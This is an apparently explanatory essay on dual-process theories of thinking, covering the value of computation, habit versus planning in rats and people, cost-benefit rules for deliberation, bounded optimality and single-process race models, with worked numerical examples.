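The theory distinguishes between deciding what to do, such as which tray to draw from, and deciding what to think about beforehand. *Selecting Computations* (2014) credits Matheson with noticing in 1968 that decision theory also applies to choosing what to think about. Matheson borrowed from Howard's work on how much a piece of information is worth to someone making a decision. Around 1990, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a method for controlling how a program searches for moves in the board game Othello.

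They defined the value of computation, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes as the expected improvement in a decision from a piece of thinking, minus the cost of the thinking. For a single piece of thinking, c, this is:

VOC(c) = E[value of the best option after c] − value of the best option now − cost(c)

E is the average over the possible results of c, weighted by their probabilities. If c could lead to further useful thinking, the full definition also includes the benefits and costs of that thinking. The best policy is to start or continue thinking whenever some piece of thinking has a positive value, and otherwise to act.

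The classical theory of rationality judges people by the actions they choose and ignores how they arrived at them. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) contrasts this theory with an approach that weighs the value of thinking against its cost. Under that approach, a person can make mistakes and still be using their time well.

In the marble problem, suppose the prize is $10. A draw from the small tray is worth $1.00 on average and a draw from the large tray 90 cents, so someone about to pick the large tray would gain 10 cents by comparing the proportions. They don't know this in advance, but if they thought there was an even chance of gaining 10 cents, the comparison would be worth 5 cents to them, perhaps too little to justify the effort. With a prize of $10,000, it would be worth $50. De Neys's measure of uncertainty, U, is the same in both cases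 unless the size of the prize changes the strength of the intuitions.

The definition leaves open how anyone could estimate the value of thinking before doing it. The most developed answers come from research on simple choices made to earn rewards, much of it with rats.

### Working for unwanted food

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, describe a typical devaluation experiment:

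1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then go to a food tray to collect a pellet.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenters put the rats off the pellets, either by letting them eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness.
3. The rats get the lever back, but pressing it no longer produces pellets, so they can't learn from new results.

The rats press much less in the last step after moderate training, but after long training they keep pressing about as much as before, even though they no longer want the food.

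The usual explanation is that the rats have two ways of choosing. Model-free control relies on stored values that past rewards have built up. In its simplest form, each reward moves the stored value of an action part of the way towards the reward:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

If a pellet is worth 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the first pellet raises the value of pressing from 0 to 0.1, the second raises it to 0.19, and after 40 pellets it is about 0.99. This value contains no information about what the reward was, so it stays the same when the rat no longer wants pellets.

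With model-based control, the rat works out the consequences of an action from what it has learned about its surroundings. Pressing the lever leads to a pellet in the tray, and going to the tray leads to eating it. If eating a pellet is now unpleasant, the rat can work out, without pressing again, that pressing is pointless. But searching through possible consequences takes time and memory, especially when there are many steps.

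Model-free control corresponds to the fast system and model-based control to the slow one. The match is loose, since a rat pressing a lever isn't reasoning the way a person comparing fractions does, but experiments with people show that model-based control, like slow thinking, depends on working memory.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) reviews evidence that the two kinds of control use different circuits in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Rats with damage to its dorsolateral part keep responding less for a reward that has lost its value, however long they train. Those with damage to the dorsomedial part form habits early. The paper also describes an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues that found the same effect of training in people. Those with little training responded less for a reward that had lost its value, while those with a lot of training didn't.

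### Letting the more certain system act

Daw, Niv and Dayan use uncertainty to explain the shift from planning to habit. In their model, the planning and habit systems each estimate the value of every action as a probability distribution, which is wider when the estimate is less certain. For each action, the model uses the mean of the narrower distribution. It then chooses an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely to be chosen.

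The two systems are uncertain for different reasons. The slow system makes good use of limited experience, because one new fact about a reward changes the value of every action that leads to it. But it can't explore every possible consequence, so each step of the search adds some error that practice doesn't remove. The fast system needs more experience, but looking up a stored value adds no error of this kind. The slow system is therefore more certain early in training, but the fast system can become more certain later.

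This also explains two exceptions. Even after long training, rats visit the food tray less once the pellets lose their appeal, although there is less evidence for this than for the lever. In the model, visiting the tray is only one step from the food, so the slow system makes little error. Rats that have learned two actions for two different foods also remain sensitive to devaluation. Their experience is spread over more actions, so the fast system never has enough recent evidence about either one.

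The model explains which system controls the choice but not what starts the slow one. Comparing the certainty of two answers requires both systems to have produced one first. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) object that the slow system would then run on every choice, even when habit is in control. De Neys objects to the same waste in parallel-competitive models. If the slow system always ran, practice also shouldn't make decisions any quicker, but it clearly does.

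Daw and colleagues had mentioned a possible remedy, in which the slow system continues at each stage of the search only if the likely benefit of a more accurate value outweighs the time or energy needed.

### Putting a price on three seconds of thought

Keramati and colleagues developed that idea into a rule for deciding whether to deliberate before the slow system has done anything. An animal or person should deliberate about an action if:

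VPI > R × T

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much better the choice would be, on average, if the chooser knew exactly what the action was worth. R is the average reward per second in the recent past, and T is the number of seconds deliberation takes, so R × T is the reward the chooser could have earned in that time.

Knowing an action's true value helps only if it changes the choice. This happens when the current favourite turns out to be worth less than the runner-up, or when another action turns out to be worth more than the favourite. The gain is the difference between the two values. The value of perfect information (VPI) about an action is the average gain over all the values the action might have, counting the gain as 0 when the choice stays the same.

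The probabilities in this average come only from the fast system, which has built them up from past rewards. The slow system contributes nothing until after the decision to use it, so the rule avoids the circularity in De Neys's argument.

Thinking has a cost because it delays all later rewards. Suppose that a reward loses 1% of its value for each second of delay, and that someone earns 0.5 a second indefinitely. Their future earnings are worth 0.5/0.01 = 50. Three seconds of thought reduce this to about 48.5, a loss of 1.5, which equals the 0.5 × 3 they would have earned in that time. The two ways of calculating the cost agree closely as long as delay reduces the value of rewards slowly.

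Suppose this person has to choose between options A and B. B is worth exactly 8. A is worth 10 on average, but is equally likely to be worth 4 or 16. Without thinking, the person would choose A. If A is worth 16, finding that out doesn't change the choice. If it is worth 4, the person switches to B and gains 4. The value of knowing what A is worth is therefore 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2. This is more than the cost of 1.5, so thinking is worthwhile.

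The table shows what happens as the numbers change.

| Situation | Possible values of A | B | Value of knowing A | Cost of thinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little practice | 4 or 16 | 8 | 2 | 1.5 | Thinks |
| Little practice, rewards twice as frequent | 4 or 16 | 8 | 2 | 3 | Takes A by habit |
| Some practice | 6 or 14 | 8 | 1 | 1.5 | Takes A by habit |
| Some practice, closer rival | 6 or 14 | 9.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | Thinks |
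| Long practice | 9 or 11 | 8 | 0 | 1.5 | Takes A by habit |

After long practice, A is better than B even at its worst, so more information about A is worthless.

Under this rule, as in De Neys's model, deliberation is more likely when two options are close, but for a different reason. In De Neys's model, Steve, who likes ice cream and cupcakes equally, has a U of 1 and has to think. Under the rule, if he is certain that each dessert is worth 10 to him, the value of perfect information is 0 and he can choose at random. De Neys's formula may describe Steve better, since people do dither over such choices, but the rule explains why dithering wastes time.

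### What the rule predicts

Keramati and colleagues simulated the devaluation experiment with 40 trials of training and with 240. After 40 trials, thinking was still worthwhile, so when the food lost its value, the simulated rats immediately became no more likely to press the lever than to go straight to the empty tray. The rats trained for 240 trials had stopped thinking after about 100, so they kept pressing the lever.

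Eventually, though, the simulated rats began to deliberate again and pressed less. The test provided no food, so the average reward rate fell towards zero and the rats lost little by taking time to think. The stored values of the two actions also moved closer together, which made information about them more useful. The model therefore predicts that overtrained animals will become slower to respond some time after the test begins.

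Evidence on decision times broadly supports this account. Rats learning a maze often pause at a junction and look back and forth, and they do this less as they learn the way. In an experiment by Pessiglione and colleagues, people learned by trial and error when to touch a screen. They took longer to start responding while they were working out the rule, and again after the experimenters reversed it without warning. The movement itself took the same time throughout, which suggests that the extra time went into deciding.

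People also take longer to choose when there are more options, although practice removes the difference. The model reproduces this pattern, but it adds the same amount of time for each option, whereas in experiments each further option adds less time than the one before.

The model also predicts that an animal choosing between two equally valuable options will keep deliberating however long it trains. In one experiment, rats trained for a long time with two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar solution. When the experimenters put them off one of these foods, the rats pressed its lever less. Daw, Niv and Dayan's model can also explain this result. If one food were much better than the other, Keramati and colleagues predict that the rats would form a habit, while on their reading of the older model the rats would go on planning. They knew of no experiment that had tested this.

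### When the price is wrong

The rule assumes that thinking reveals exactly what an action is worth. If thinking about A gave the right answer only 75% of the time, the value of thinking in the first example would fall from 2 to 0.5, which is less than the 1.5 needed to justify three seconds of thought. When the answer was 4, A would still be worth 7 on average (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 16), so switching to B would gain only 1, and this would happen half the time.

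The assumption is least realistic at the start of learning. The fast system's estimates are then highly uncertain, so thinking looks valuable, but the slow system has no information to work with. Keramati and colleagues accept this but argue that this stage is short, and that animals can often learn a good deal about a new situation by looking around. People can also receive instructions.

Instructions, however, are another problem for the rule, because it ignores information in the slow system. If a friend says that A has just got much worse, that is an excellent reason to reconsider A. But the remark doesn't change the values the fast system has learned from experience, so the calculation comes out the same. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation too.

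A proposed experiment would test whether the slow system's knowledge matters. A rat learns to find food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, and training stops while it is still planning its route. The experimenters then place it directly in that arm a few times, with food there only at random or not at all. This makes the slow system less certain but gives the habit of turning right or left no new evidence. If the model is right, the rat should still head for the same place when it next starts from the opposite end of the maze. If it makes its usual turn and goes to the wrong arm, the model is false.

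The fast system's uncertainty can also be misleading. Suppose that after long practice it estimates A's value at 9 or 11, and then the true value suddenly drops to 2. Switching to B, which is worth 8, would gain 6, but the fast system's outdated distribution implies that thinking would gain nothing, because both 9 and 11 are higher than 8. The model is supposed to explain this mistake in overtrained rats.

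The same mistake could occur in the bat-and-ball problem. Suppose each correct answer on a test earns one mark and a person earns about one mark a minute. In the ten seconds it takes to check "10 cents", they could earn about 0.17 marks on other questions. Someone who is 95% sure of the answer can expect to gain at most 0.05 marks by checking, so it makes sense to move on. Someone who is only 60% sure could expect to gain up to 0.4 and should check. The first person's decision is reasonable given their confidence, but under this rule, as under De Neys's formula, people don't check wrong answers they are confident about.

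A smaller weakness is that the rule considers one action at a time. Suppose A is worth 8 or 12 and B is worth 5 or 9. Learning only one of the values never changes the choice of A, because even 8 is better than B's average of 7, and even 9 is less than A's average of 10. But one time in four A is worth 8 and B is worth 9, so learning both has some benefit. Russell and Wefald's full definition includes this benefit because it counts what later thinking could add.

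### Do people weigh the costs?

Much of the evidence from people comes from a game that Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) describe in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Players choose one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, players pick one of two aliens, who may give them treasure.

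Suppose a ship that usually goes to the red planet lands on the purple one, and the player finds treasure there. A purely model-free player is more likely to take the same ship again because it had led to treasure, while a model-based player is more likely to take the other ship because it usually goes to the purple planet. Most people's choices show a mixture of the two strategies, and researchers can estimate how much each contributes.

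Planning in this game depends on mental resources. When Otto and colleagues made players remember numbers while they played, the signs of planning almost disappeared. *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) reports that disrupting an area at the front right of the brain also made people rely more on model-free control. These experiments show that planning takes mental effort, but they don't show that people weigh this effort against the benefits.

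Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, used brain imaging to look for the process that arbitrates between planning (model-based learning) and habit (model-free learning). In their model, the system whose recent predictions have been more reliable gets more control. Activity in two regions of the prefrontal cortex tracked how reliable each system was and how the two compared. When planning had more control, these regions' connections with areas that represent model-free values also changed, in a way that suggests the brain favours planning by suppressing habit. The evidence is correlational, so these regions might track the arbitration without controlling it.

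Reliability is easy to track, because each system needs only a running record of how wrong its predictions have been, but it leaves out the effort of planning. Kim, Park and colleagues therefore varied the difficulty of planning in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (2019). Their 24 participants made two choices in a row to win tokens. The second choice had either two options or four, and the results of each choice were either fairly predictable (90% to 10%) or completely unpredictable (50% to 50%).

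Kim and colleagues found that people tended to plan more when they had more options, although the researchers had expected them to fall back on habit. People turned to habit only when the results were also unpredictable. A cost-benefit account can explain this, since extra options make planning harder but also mean that planning can improve the results more. When the results are unpredictable, planning brings little benefit. But because the account can explain either more or less planning, it is hard to refute unless researchers measure how much planning improves the results.

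Kool and colleagues found that planning brought almost no extra reward in the original spaceship game. Among 197 players, the correlation between planning and earnings was only 0.10, too small to rule out chance. They designed a new version with two pairs of ships. In each pair, one ship always went to the red planet and the other to the purple one. A player who planned could apply what they had learned with one pair to the other, while a model-free player had to learn about each pair separately. In this version, the correlation was 0.55 among 184 players.

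Players then learned before each round whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large. High stakes made people plan more in the new game, but not in the original game, where planning didn't help. This is the best evidence that people weigh the benefits of planning against the effort it takes, because a general tendency to try harder for more money should have affected both games. Reliability can't explain the result either, since multiplying the rewards doesn't make anyone's predictions more accurate.

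Kool and colleagues say that Keramati's model also has trouble with this result, because it still depends on uncertainty about stored values. That criticism seems too harsh for the new game. If the fast system took the announcement into account, fivefold stakes would raise the value of knowing A in the worked example from 2 to 10. The cost would hardly change, because it depends on the average reward over many rounds. The original game is harder for the model to explain. The model assumes that planning always gives perfect information, so higher stakes should have increased planning there too.

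Kool and colleagues suggest instead that people learn from experience how much reward planning and habit each bring in a given task. A person would store a value for each way of choosing, much as the fast system stores values for actions, and subtract an extra penalty from the value of planning.

Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, tested whether people can learn when planning is worthwhile. They gave 140 students the new game in two phases of 125 rounds. In the first phase, one group saw the same pair of ships as in the previous round 80% of the time, so repeating a successful choice usually worked. The second group saw the other pair 80% of the time and had more to gain from planning. Nobody told the students about this difference. In the second phase, both groups saw repeated and changed pairs equally often, and the second group planned more, by 0.4 standard deviations,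 a fairly small effect.

The result fits the idea that people learn what planning is worth. But the students who had seen more changes had also had more practice at applying what they learned from one pair of ships to the other, so planning may have become easier for them. That would still be consistent with a cost-benefit account, but the students would have learned to plan with less effort rather than learned that planning is worthwhile.

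### When more uncertainty means less thinking

A recent experiment seems at first to contradict Keramati's rule. Hu, Don and Worthy (2025), in *Distributional dual-process model predicts strategic shifts in decision-making under uncertainty*, studied choices between an option that people had seen rewarded more often and one that gave larger rewards on average. Counting how often an option has been rewarded is a quick substitute for working out its average reward.

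*Capturing Strategic Shifts in An Uncertain World*, an account of the research by the same team, describes three conditions with the same average rewards but different amounts of variation. When the rewards varied a lot, people preferred the option that had paid more often. With moderate variation they had no clear preference, and with little variation they preferred the more valuable option. Hu and colleagues explain this with a model that combines a frequency-based system with a value-based one and gives more weight to whichever is less uncertain. It predicted people's choices much better than standard learning models did.

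In Keramati's model, uncertainty makes people think more, whereas here it made them rely on a shortcut. This is because Keramati's slow system can always find out what an option is worth, but a person who has seen only a limited number of widely varying rewards can't work out the true average however hard they think. Uncertainty in the fast system is a reason to deliberate only if deliberation can reduce it, and a rule based only on the fast system can't take this into account.

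The comparison with habit and planning is limited, because counting rewards and averaging them are both ways of summarising past rewards, and neither involves working out the consequences of a sequence of actions. Hu and colleagues' model also has the drawback of Daw's, because it weighs the two systems by their uncertainty, so both have to evaluate the options before either can be left out.

### How separate are habit and planning?

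Some evidence suggests that the two systems overlap, although all these models treat them as distinct. Researchers had long linked activity in the ventral striatum to model-free learning, because it rises and falls with the difference between the reward a person expects and the one they get. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) found that this activity reflected model-based expectations too. The mix of model-free and model-based expectations in the signal matched the mix of habit and planning in people's choices. A signal once attributed to the fast system therefore seems to carry some results of planning.

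The models separate the two systems less strictly than they appear to. In Keramati's simulations, the slow system searches at most three steps ahead and then uses the fast system's stored values for everything beyond that. In the model that Held and colleagues fitted to their data, planning uses knowledge of which ship leads to which planet, but the value of each planet comes from model-free learning. The slow system therefore plans with values learned by the fast one, and if these are wrong, careful planning can still lead to a bad choice.

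Habits can also trigger planning. Kool and colleagues give the example of someone who routinely checks the traffic before leaving work. The person then uses that information to plan a route, even though the two systems never competed for control.

Arbitration may not be limited to fast and slow systems either. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, a 2025 study of monkeys, examined a more basic choice between learning which object brings a reward and learning which action does. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum relied more on learning about actions and responded faster. The researchers suggest that learning about objects takes more effort, and that the damage made the monkeys favour the easier strategy without necessarily impairing arbitration. Neither strategy requires the planning that a rat needs to stop working for unwanted food, so the brain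 could also weigh effort against reward within what two-system models treat as fast thinking.

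## Why there would be two systems, and what it costs to choose between them

Keramati's rule counts three seconds of planning as a loss but counts no loss for deciding whether to plan. If people should think only when the benefit outweighs the loss, the same test applies to thinking about whether to think, and so on without end. In practice everyone stops somewhere. Lin (2014), in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, says the difficulty is explaining what makes it rational to stop.

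### Why exact answers don't pay

In the earlier example, thinking for three seconds meant giving up 1.5. With little practice, the thinking was worth 2, a net gain of 0.5. After long practice it was worth nothing, a net loss of 1.5. If the two situations are equally common, someone who always thinks does 0.5 worse per decision on average than someone who never thinks. Someone who thinks only when it produces a net gain does 0.25 better than someone who never thinks.

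Each second of thinking subtracts 0.5 here, so half a second cancels that gain of 0.25. Someone who takes a full second to apply the rule exactly ends up 0.25 worse off than if they hadn't thought at all.

Going up another level doesn't help. Thinking about thinking can at best lead to the right decision about whether to think, so all the higher levels together can gain no more than the same 0.25, and each takes time.

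The exact calculation can also be harder than the original problem. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) describes someone who can mentally simulate the results of different actions before choosing one, with a small penalty for each simulation. To plan this thinking perfectly, they would have to compare every possible series of simulations, of any length. Suppose there are two actions and each simulation comes out good or bad. Each step can then go four ways, so ten steps can unfold in just over a million ways (4¹⁰). Many of these lead to the same tally of good and bad results, but a program that merged them would still have 1,001 tallies to consider. Without this planning, the person would only have to run a few simulations and pick the action that did better.

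### Judging the whole program

Economists met the regress when they tried to model people with limited time and ability. Their models often assume that people choose the best way of deciding, which seems to require the unlimited reasoning the models were meant to rule out. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) shows that the assumption can be consistent. If the regress continues past every finite level, it yields a description of all the options as the person perceives them, including every way to perceive them better. The person then picks whichever option looks best. This result helps justify the economists' models, but it doesn't explain how a real person stops, because nobody can work through infinitely many levels.

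The usual way out in computer science is to stop asking whether each decision was made in the best way. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, start from an older standard by the statistician I. J. Good, who wanted to maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". They read this as a demand to find the best thinking for each decision, and object that finding it may be extremely expensive. They propose judging the whole program that produces the decisions, a standard they call bounded optimality. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, write it as:

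P_opt = argmax V(f(P, M), E, U), over all programs P that machine M can run

Here f(P, M) is the behaviour that results from running program P on machine M, E is the environment, U measures success and V is the expected score. "Argmax" selects the program with the highest score. The formula needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because the environment changes while a program runs, and one that thinks too long scores badly. The standard is attainable by definition, since the comparison includes only programs the machine can run.

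A crude rule can do well by this standard. Suppose a person thinks whenever a situation feels unfamiliar. The feeling takes a tenth of a second to register, which lowers the payoff by 0.05, and it is wrong 10% of the time in both kinds of situation. On average the person gains 0.225 from thinking when they should and loses 0.075 from thinking when they shouldn't. Subtracting the 0.05 for the delay leaves them 0.10 ahead per decision, whereas the exact calculation left them 0.25 behind.

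The person will still sometimes do the wrong thing for a good reason. The philosophy paper *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* calls this rational irrationality and describes two common replies to it and to the regress. One is to weaken the standards of rationality. The other is to judge an action by the thinking that produced it, so a sensible way of deciding can excuse a poor decision. Bounded optimality is closer to the second reply, but it doesn't make the poor decision a good one.

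A person or process still has to find the program. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, argue that evolution, development and learning have already done most of this search, so people seldom have to do it when they face a decision. Any rewards lost in the search are spread over many decisions. If learning the rule about unfamiliar situations means losing 20 in rewards, the rule makes up for that loss after 200 decisions. They accept that evolution and learning have limits too, and that people may need rough rules for choosing among their rough rules.

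Some evidence suggests that the choice between systems can be learned. In *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), Lieder and Griffiths explain a range of classic findings by assuming that people learn how well each way of thinking works. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) built a program that learns which computations to make. It came close to the best possible performance in three test domains, and was useful in a simulated emergency even after they counted the time it spent choosing. Lieder and Griffiths cite work in which human planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time spent, although it matched the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

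### One system, two or 93

Choosing how to think takes less computation when there are fewer ways of thinking to choose from. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, use this to explain why a mind might have two systems. In their model, a decision-maker picks from a short menu of systems, each of which does a different amount of computation, instead of deciding after every step whether to continue. The drawback of a shorter menu is that it is harder to match the effort to the problem.

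They looked for the best menu in two settings: a single choice between two options, and planning in a Markov decision process. In this standard model, each action earns some reward and leads, partly by chance, to a new situation. The odds of each new situation depend only on the present situation and the action. The spaceship game is a small example.

In both settings, the best number of systems depended on how variable the environment was and how costly it was to choose between systems. When two was best, one system was fast but made more errors, and the other was slow but accurate. The follow-up, *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021), addresses why there should be two systems "rather than, say, one or 93". Under a plausible range of conditions, the best design had a fast system that didn't deliberate at all and a slow one that was more accurate because it deliberated.

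An example with made-up numbers shows where these results come from. A correct answer earns 10 points. Running the medium system deducts 1 point and running the slow one deducts 2, while the fast one has no deduction. The table gives each system's accuracy, followed by its average score after deductions.

| System | Easy problems | Middling problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 95%, 9.5 points | 70%, 7.0 points | 50%, 5.0 points |
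| Medium | 97%, 8.7 points | 90%, 8.0 points | 60%, 5.0 points |
| Slow | 99%, 7.9 points | 95%, 7.5 points | 90%, 7.0 points |

Suppose 60% of problems are easy, 20% are medium and 20% are hard, and the decision-maker picks the best available system for each one. Each system after the first adds a penalty to every decision, whichever system the decision-maker uses.

| Menu | No charge | Charge of 0.05 | Charge of 0.2 | Charge of 0.6 |
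|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |
| Fast and slow | 8.60 | 8.55 | 8.40 | 8.00 |
| All three | 8.70 | 8.60 | 8.30 | 7.50 |

Without a penalty for adding systems, having more is always at least as good as having fewer. Two systems are best when the penalty is between 0.1 and 0.5. Below 0.1, all three are best, and above 0.5, the fast system alone is best.

The medium system adds so little because the slow one already does nearly as well on middling problems. Adding it would gain half a point on a fifth of the problems, or 0.1 points on average. This is also why the best pair is fast and slow. The other two pairs each handle one end of the range badly, so before the charge, fast and medium together score 8.30, and medium and slow score 8.22.

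The best number of systems also depends on the mix of problems. If 95% were easy and the rest hard, adding the slow system would gain only 0.1, so at a charge of 0.2 the fast system should work alone. If 30% were easy, 50% medium and 20% hard, using all three systems together would score 7.85 at the same charge, slightly more than the 7.81 for the best pair.

The scores so far assume that the right system is always chosen, which is optimistic. A slow system helps much less when people can't tell which problems need it. Suppose half the hard problems look easy, as the bat and ball problem does to many people, and go to the fast system by mistake. At a charge of 0.2, the score for the fast and slow pair falls from 8.40 to 8.20, and its lead over the fast system alone shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1.

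People may choose between systems without reasoning, by habits learned from past rewards. In the 2021 paper, Milli and colleagues point out that even then, people with more systems take longer to learn about them and make poor choices in the meantime. If it took 20 tries to learn how well one system does on one kind of problem, it would take 120 tries to learn about two systems on three kinds of problem, and 5,580 to learn about 93 systems on the same three kinds.

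### A good design and an actual mind

These results show when two systems would be a good design, but they don't show that people have two, because evolution and learning might not have found the best design, especially if others are nearly as good. At a charge of 0.2, a mind with all three systems scores 8.30, compared with 8.40 for the best pair, so there is little pressure to lose the third. Lieder and Griffiths make the same general point about cases where many mechanisms perform almost equally well.

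The conclusion also depends heavily on the charge, which nobody has measured directly. In the example, one, two or three systems can be best, depending on the value of the charge, which a theorist is free to choose. Lieder and Griffiths warn that careless assumptions about mental limits can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They recommend measuring the limits independently, or at least testing a model on findings it wasn't built to explain.

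There is some evidence that choosing between two ways of doing a task itself takes effort. In *Dual-Routes and the Cost of Determining Least-Costs*, Phillips, Takeda and Sugimoto (2017) gave people visual search tasks in which they could find the target by a single feature or by a combination of features, and varied how hard each route was. People tended to take the easier route, but the effort of working out which was easier also influenced them, and they compared the routes only under some conditions. These results are little evidence about how many systems people have.

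Even if the design argument is right, it supports a weaker claim than the one Evans and Stanovich defend. The systems it considers differ in how much computation they do, which alone doesn't make them different in type. A single process that usually stops at one of two points, one early and one late, would fit the argument equally well. We would need experiments to find out whether explaining people's behaviour requires more than one process.

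Another difference is that Milli's decision-maker picks a system before running it, whereas in a default-interventionist model the fast system always runs first. The two arrangements can be combined if the fast system takes almost no effort to run and its answer comes with a feeling of doubt. The decision-maker could then use that doubt as the low-effort rule for choosing between systems.

Another limitation is that the menu is fixed, while people change theirs through practice. If practice raised the fast system's accuracy to 90% on middling and hard problems, the fast system would score 9 points on each, more than either slower system, and there would be no reason to keep a second system for these problems. But people may need the slow system to get that practice. Comparing fixed menus leaves out this benefit, so it could undervalue slow thinking early in life or in a new job.

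Milli and colleagues conclude that people's mistakes and inconsistencies needn't be signs of irrationality, because they might come from the best possible use of limited resources. But even though a good design will produce some wrong answers, any particular wrong answer may still come from a bad design. Someone who writes "10 cents" may have a sensible policy of trusting easy answers, or a badly trained sense of which questions need checking.

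In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for having two systems. They argue that it helps an agent to keep its own behaviour simple enough to describe briefly. "Take the usual road unless it is closed" is much shorter than a separate instruction for every day of the year. Their model based on this idea reproduces two-system effects in self-control, learning from rewards, and judgement. If both explanations predict a simple process alongside a complex one, finding such a pair can't decide between them. A better test would be to make choosing easier, for instance by labelling each problem with its difficulty. If people use only two levels of effort because choosing among more is hard, they should then start to use more.

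## Whether one process can explain the same behaviour

Someone who answers "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem at once and someone who takes a minute to reach "5 cents" might be using the same process and stopping at different times. Critics have long said that the evidence for two systems is also compatible with a single system. More recently, researchers have made versions of this idea precise enough to compare with people's answers, response times and confidence.

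### Features that come apart

Older two-system theories assumed that speed, low effort, lack of awareness and lack of control occur together. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, questioned the coherence of such theories and the evidence for them. One of their main objections was that these features don't reliably occur together.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, concentrate on four features of a mental process: whether it is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. They argue that nobody has shown that these features correlate, let alone that they form two clusters. In their bat-and-ball example, quoted in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, the thought of "10 cents" is intentional because it comes only to people who are trying to solve the problem. It is also uncontrollable, since nobody has found an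 experimental way to make people think of 8 cents or 13 cents first. The usual lists put intentional processes with slow thinking and uncontrollable ones with fast thinking, so "10 cents" has a feature of each.

Evans and Stanovich had already replied that one defining feature is enough and that the other features only tend to accompany it. They repeated this in 2018 with Pennycook, De Neys and Thompson. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a theory can't predict anything if its single defining feature is unrelated to anything else. They also quote four of these five researchers describing fast thinking with much the same features as the old list.

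The first half of that answer criticises a position that two-system theorists don't need to hold. Evans and Stanovich expect the features to be imperfectly correlated, and they say when a correlation should disappear. For example, intelligent people usually do better on reasoning problems, but the advantage largely vanishes on versions of Wason's card problem whose realistic content makes the right answer intuitive. Evans and Stanovich predict this pattern from the link between slow thinking and working memory. The critics' objection to the long lists of features is stronger, because a researcher who finds that a judgement is fast can't conclude that it is also unconscious or unintended. Sherman and Klein conclude that researchers have to test which features a process has.

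### One kind of rule

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgements are both based on rules, so there is no need for two kinds of process. One of their examples is belief bias, the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions are believable. Evans and Stanovich give the results of three experiments from 1983 in which people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises:

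| Argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 89% accepted | 56% accepted |
| Invalid | 71% accepted | 10% accepted |

Logic and belief both clearly influence the answer. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer see this as a conflict between two rules. Evans and Stanovich accept that conflict alone shows only that there are two influences, but they object that "rule" is too broad a word to settle whether one process is at work. Any process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so two very different mechanisms could both be rule-based. This objection seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument from rules.

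Evans and Stanovich rely on other evidence for two processes. When people have little time or have to remember something else, their answers become less logical and more influenced by belief. If these restrictions only made the task harder, people should guess more, which would also weaken the influence of belief. Brain imaging suggests that people use different areas when they follow logic than when they follow belief, including parts of the right prefrontal cortex that other research links to self-control. People who get a problem right can usually explain their reasoning, but nobody explains a wrong answer by saying the conclusion was believable.

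These findings are harder to explain with a single process, but a good model of how people accumulate evidence can explain at least the first.

### Answers in a race

In a race model, each possible answer has its own running total of evidence (Heathcote and Matzke, 2022). The totals grow at different average rates, with some randomness, and the first to reach a boundary determines the answer. Race models are a type of evidence-accumulation model. *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) lists the trade-off between speed and accuracy among the basic facts that evidence-accumulation models explain.

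A simplified race shows where the trade-off comes from. Suppose a person considers one clue at a time, and each clue adds one point to either the right answer or the wrong one. The person chooses the first answer to reach the boundary.

| Boundary | Clues needed | Right answers if 60% of clues favour the right answer | Right answers if 40% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 3 to 5 | 68% | 32% |
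| 10 | 10 to 19 | 81% | 19% |

If most clues point the right way, raising the boundary makes choices slower but more accurate. Only the stopping point changes, not the process itself. But if most clues point the wrong way, thinking for longer makes people less accurate, because they make the same mistake more consistently.

Beucler, Purcell and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Modeling of Heuristic and Base-rate Integration in Reasoning*, make a related prediction about problems like the one about Person L. They gave 151 people 240 problems each, varying the group sizes and how strongly the description suggested one group, as measured with language models. About 54% of participants relied mostly on the stereotype, 17% mostly on the group sizes, and 28% on both. A single-process model, in which each person has their own fixed weights for the two sources of information, reproduced the main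 patterns in choices, response times and confidence.

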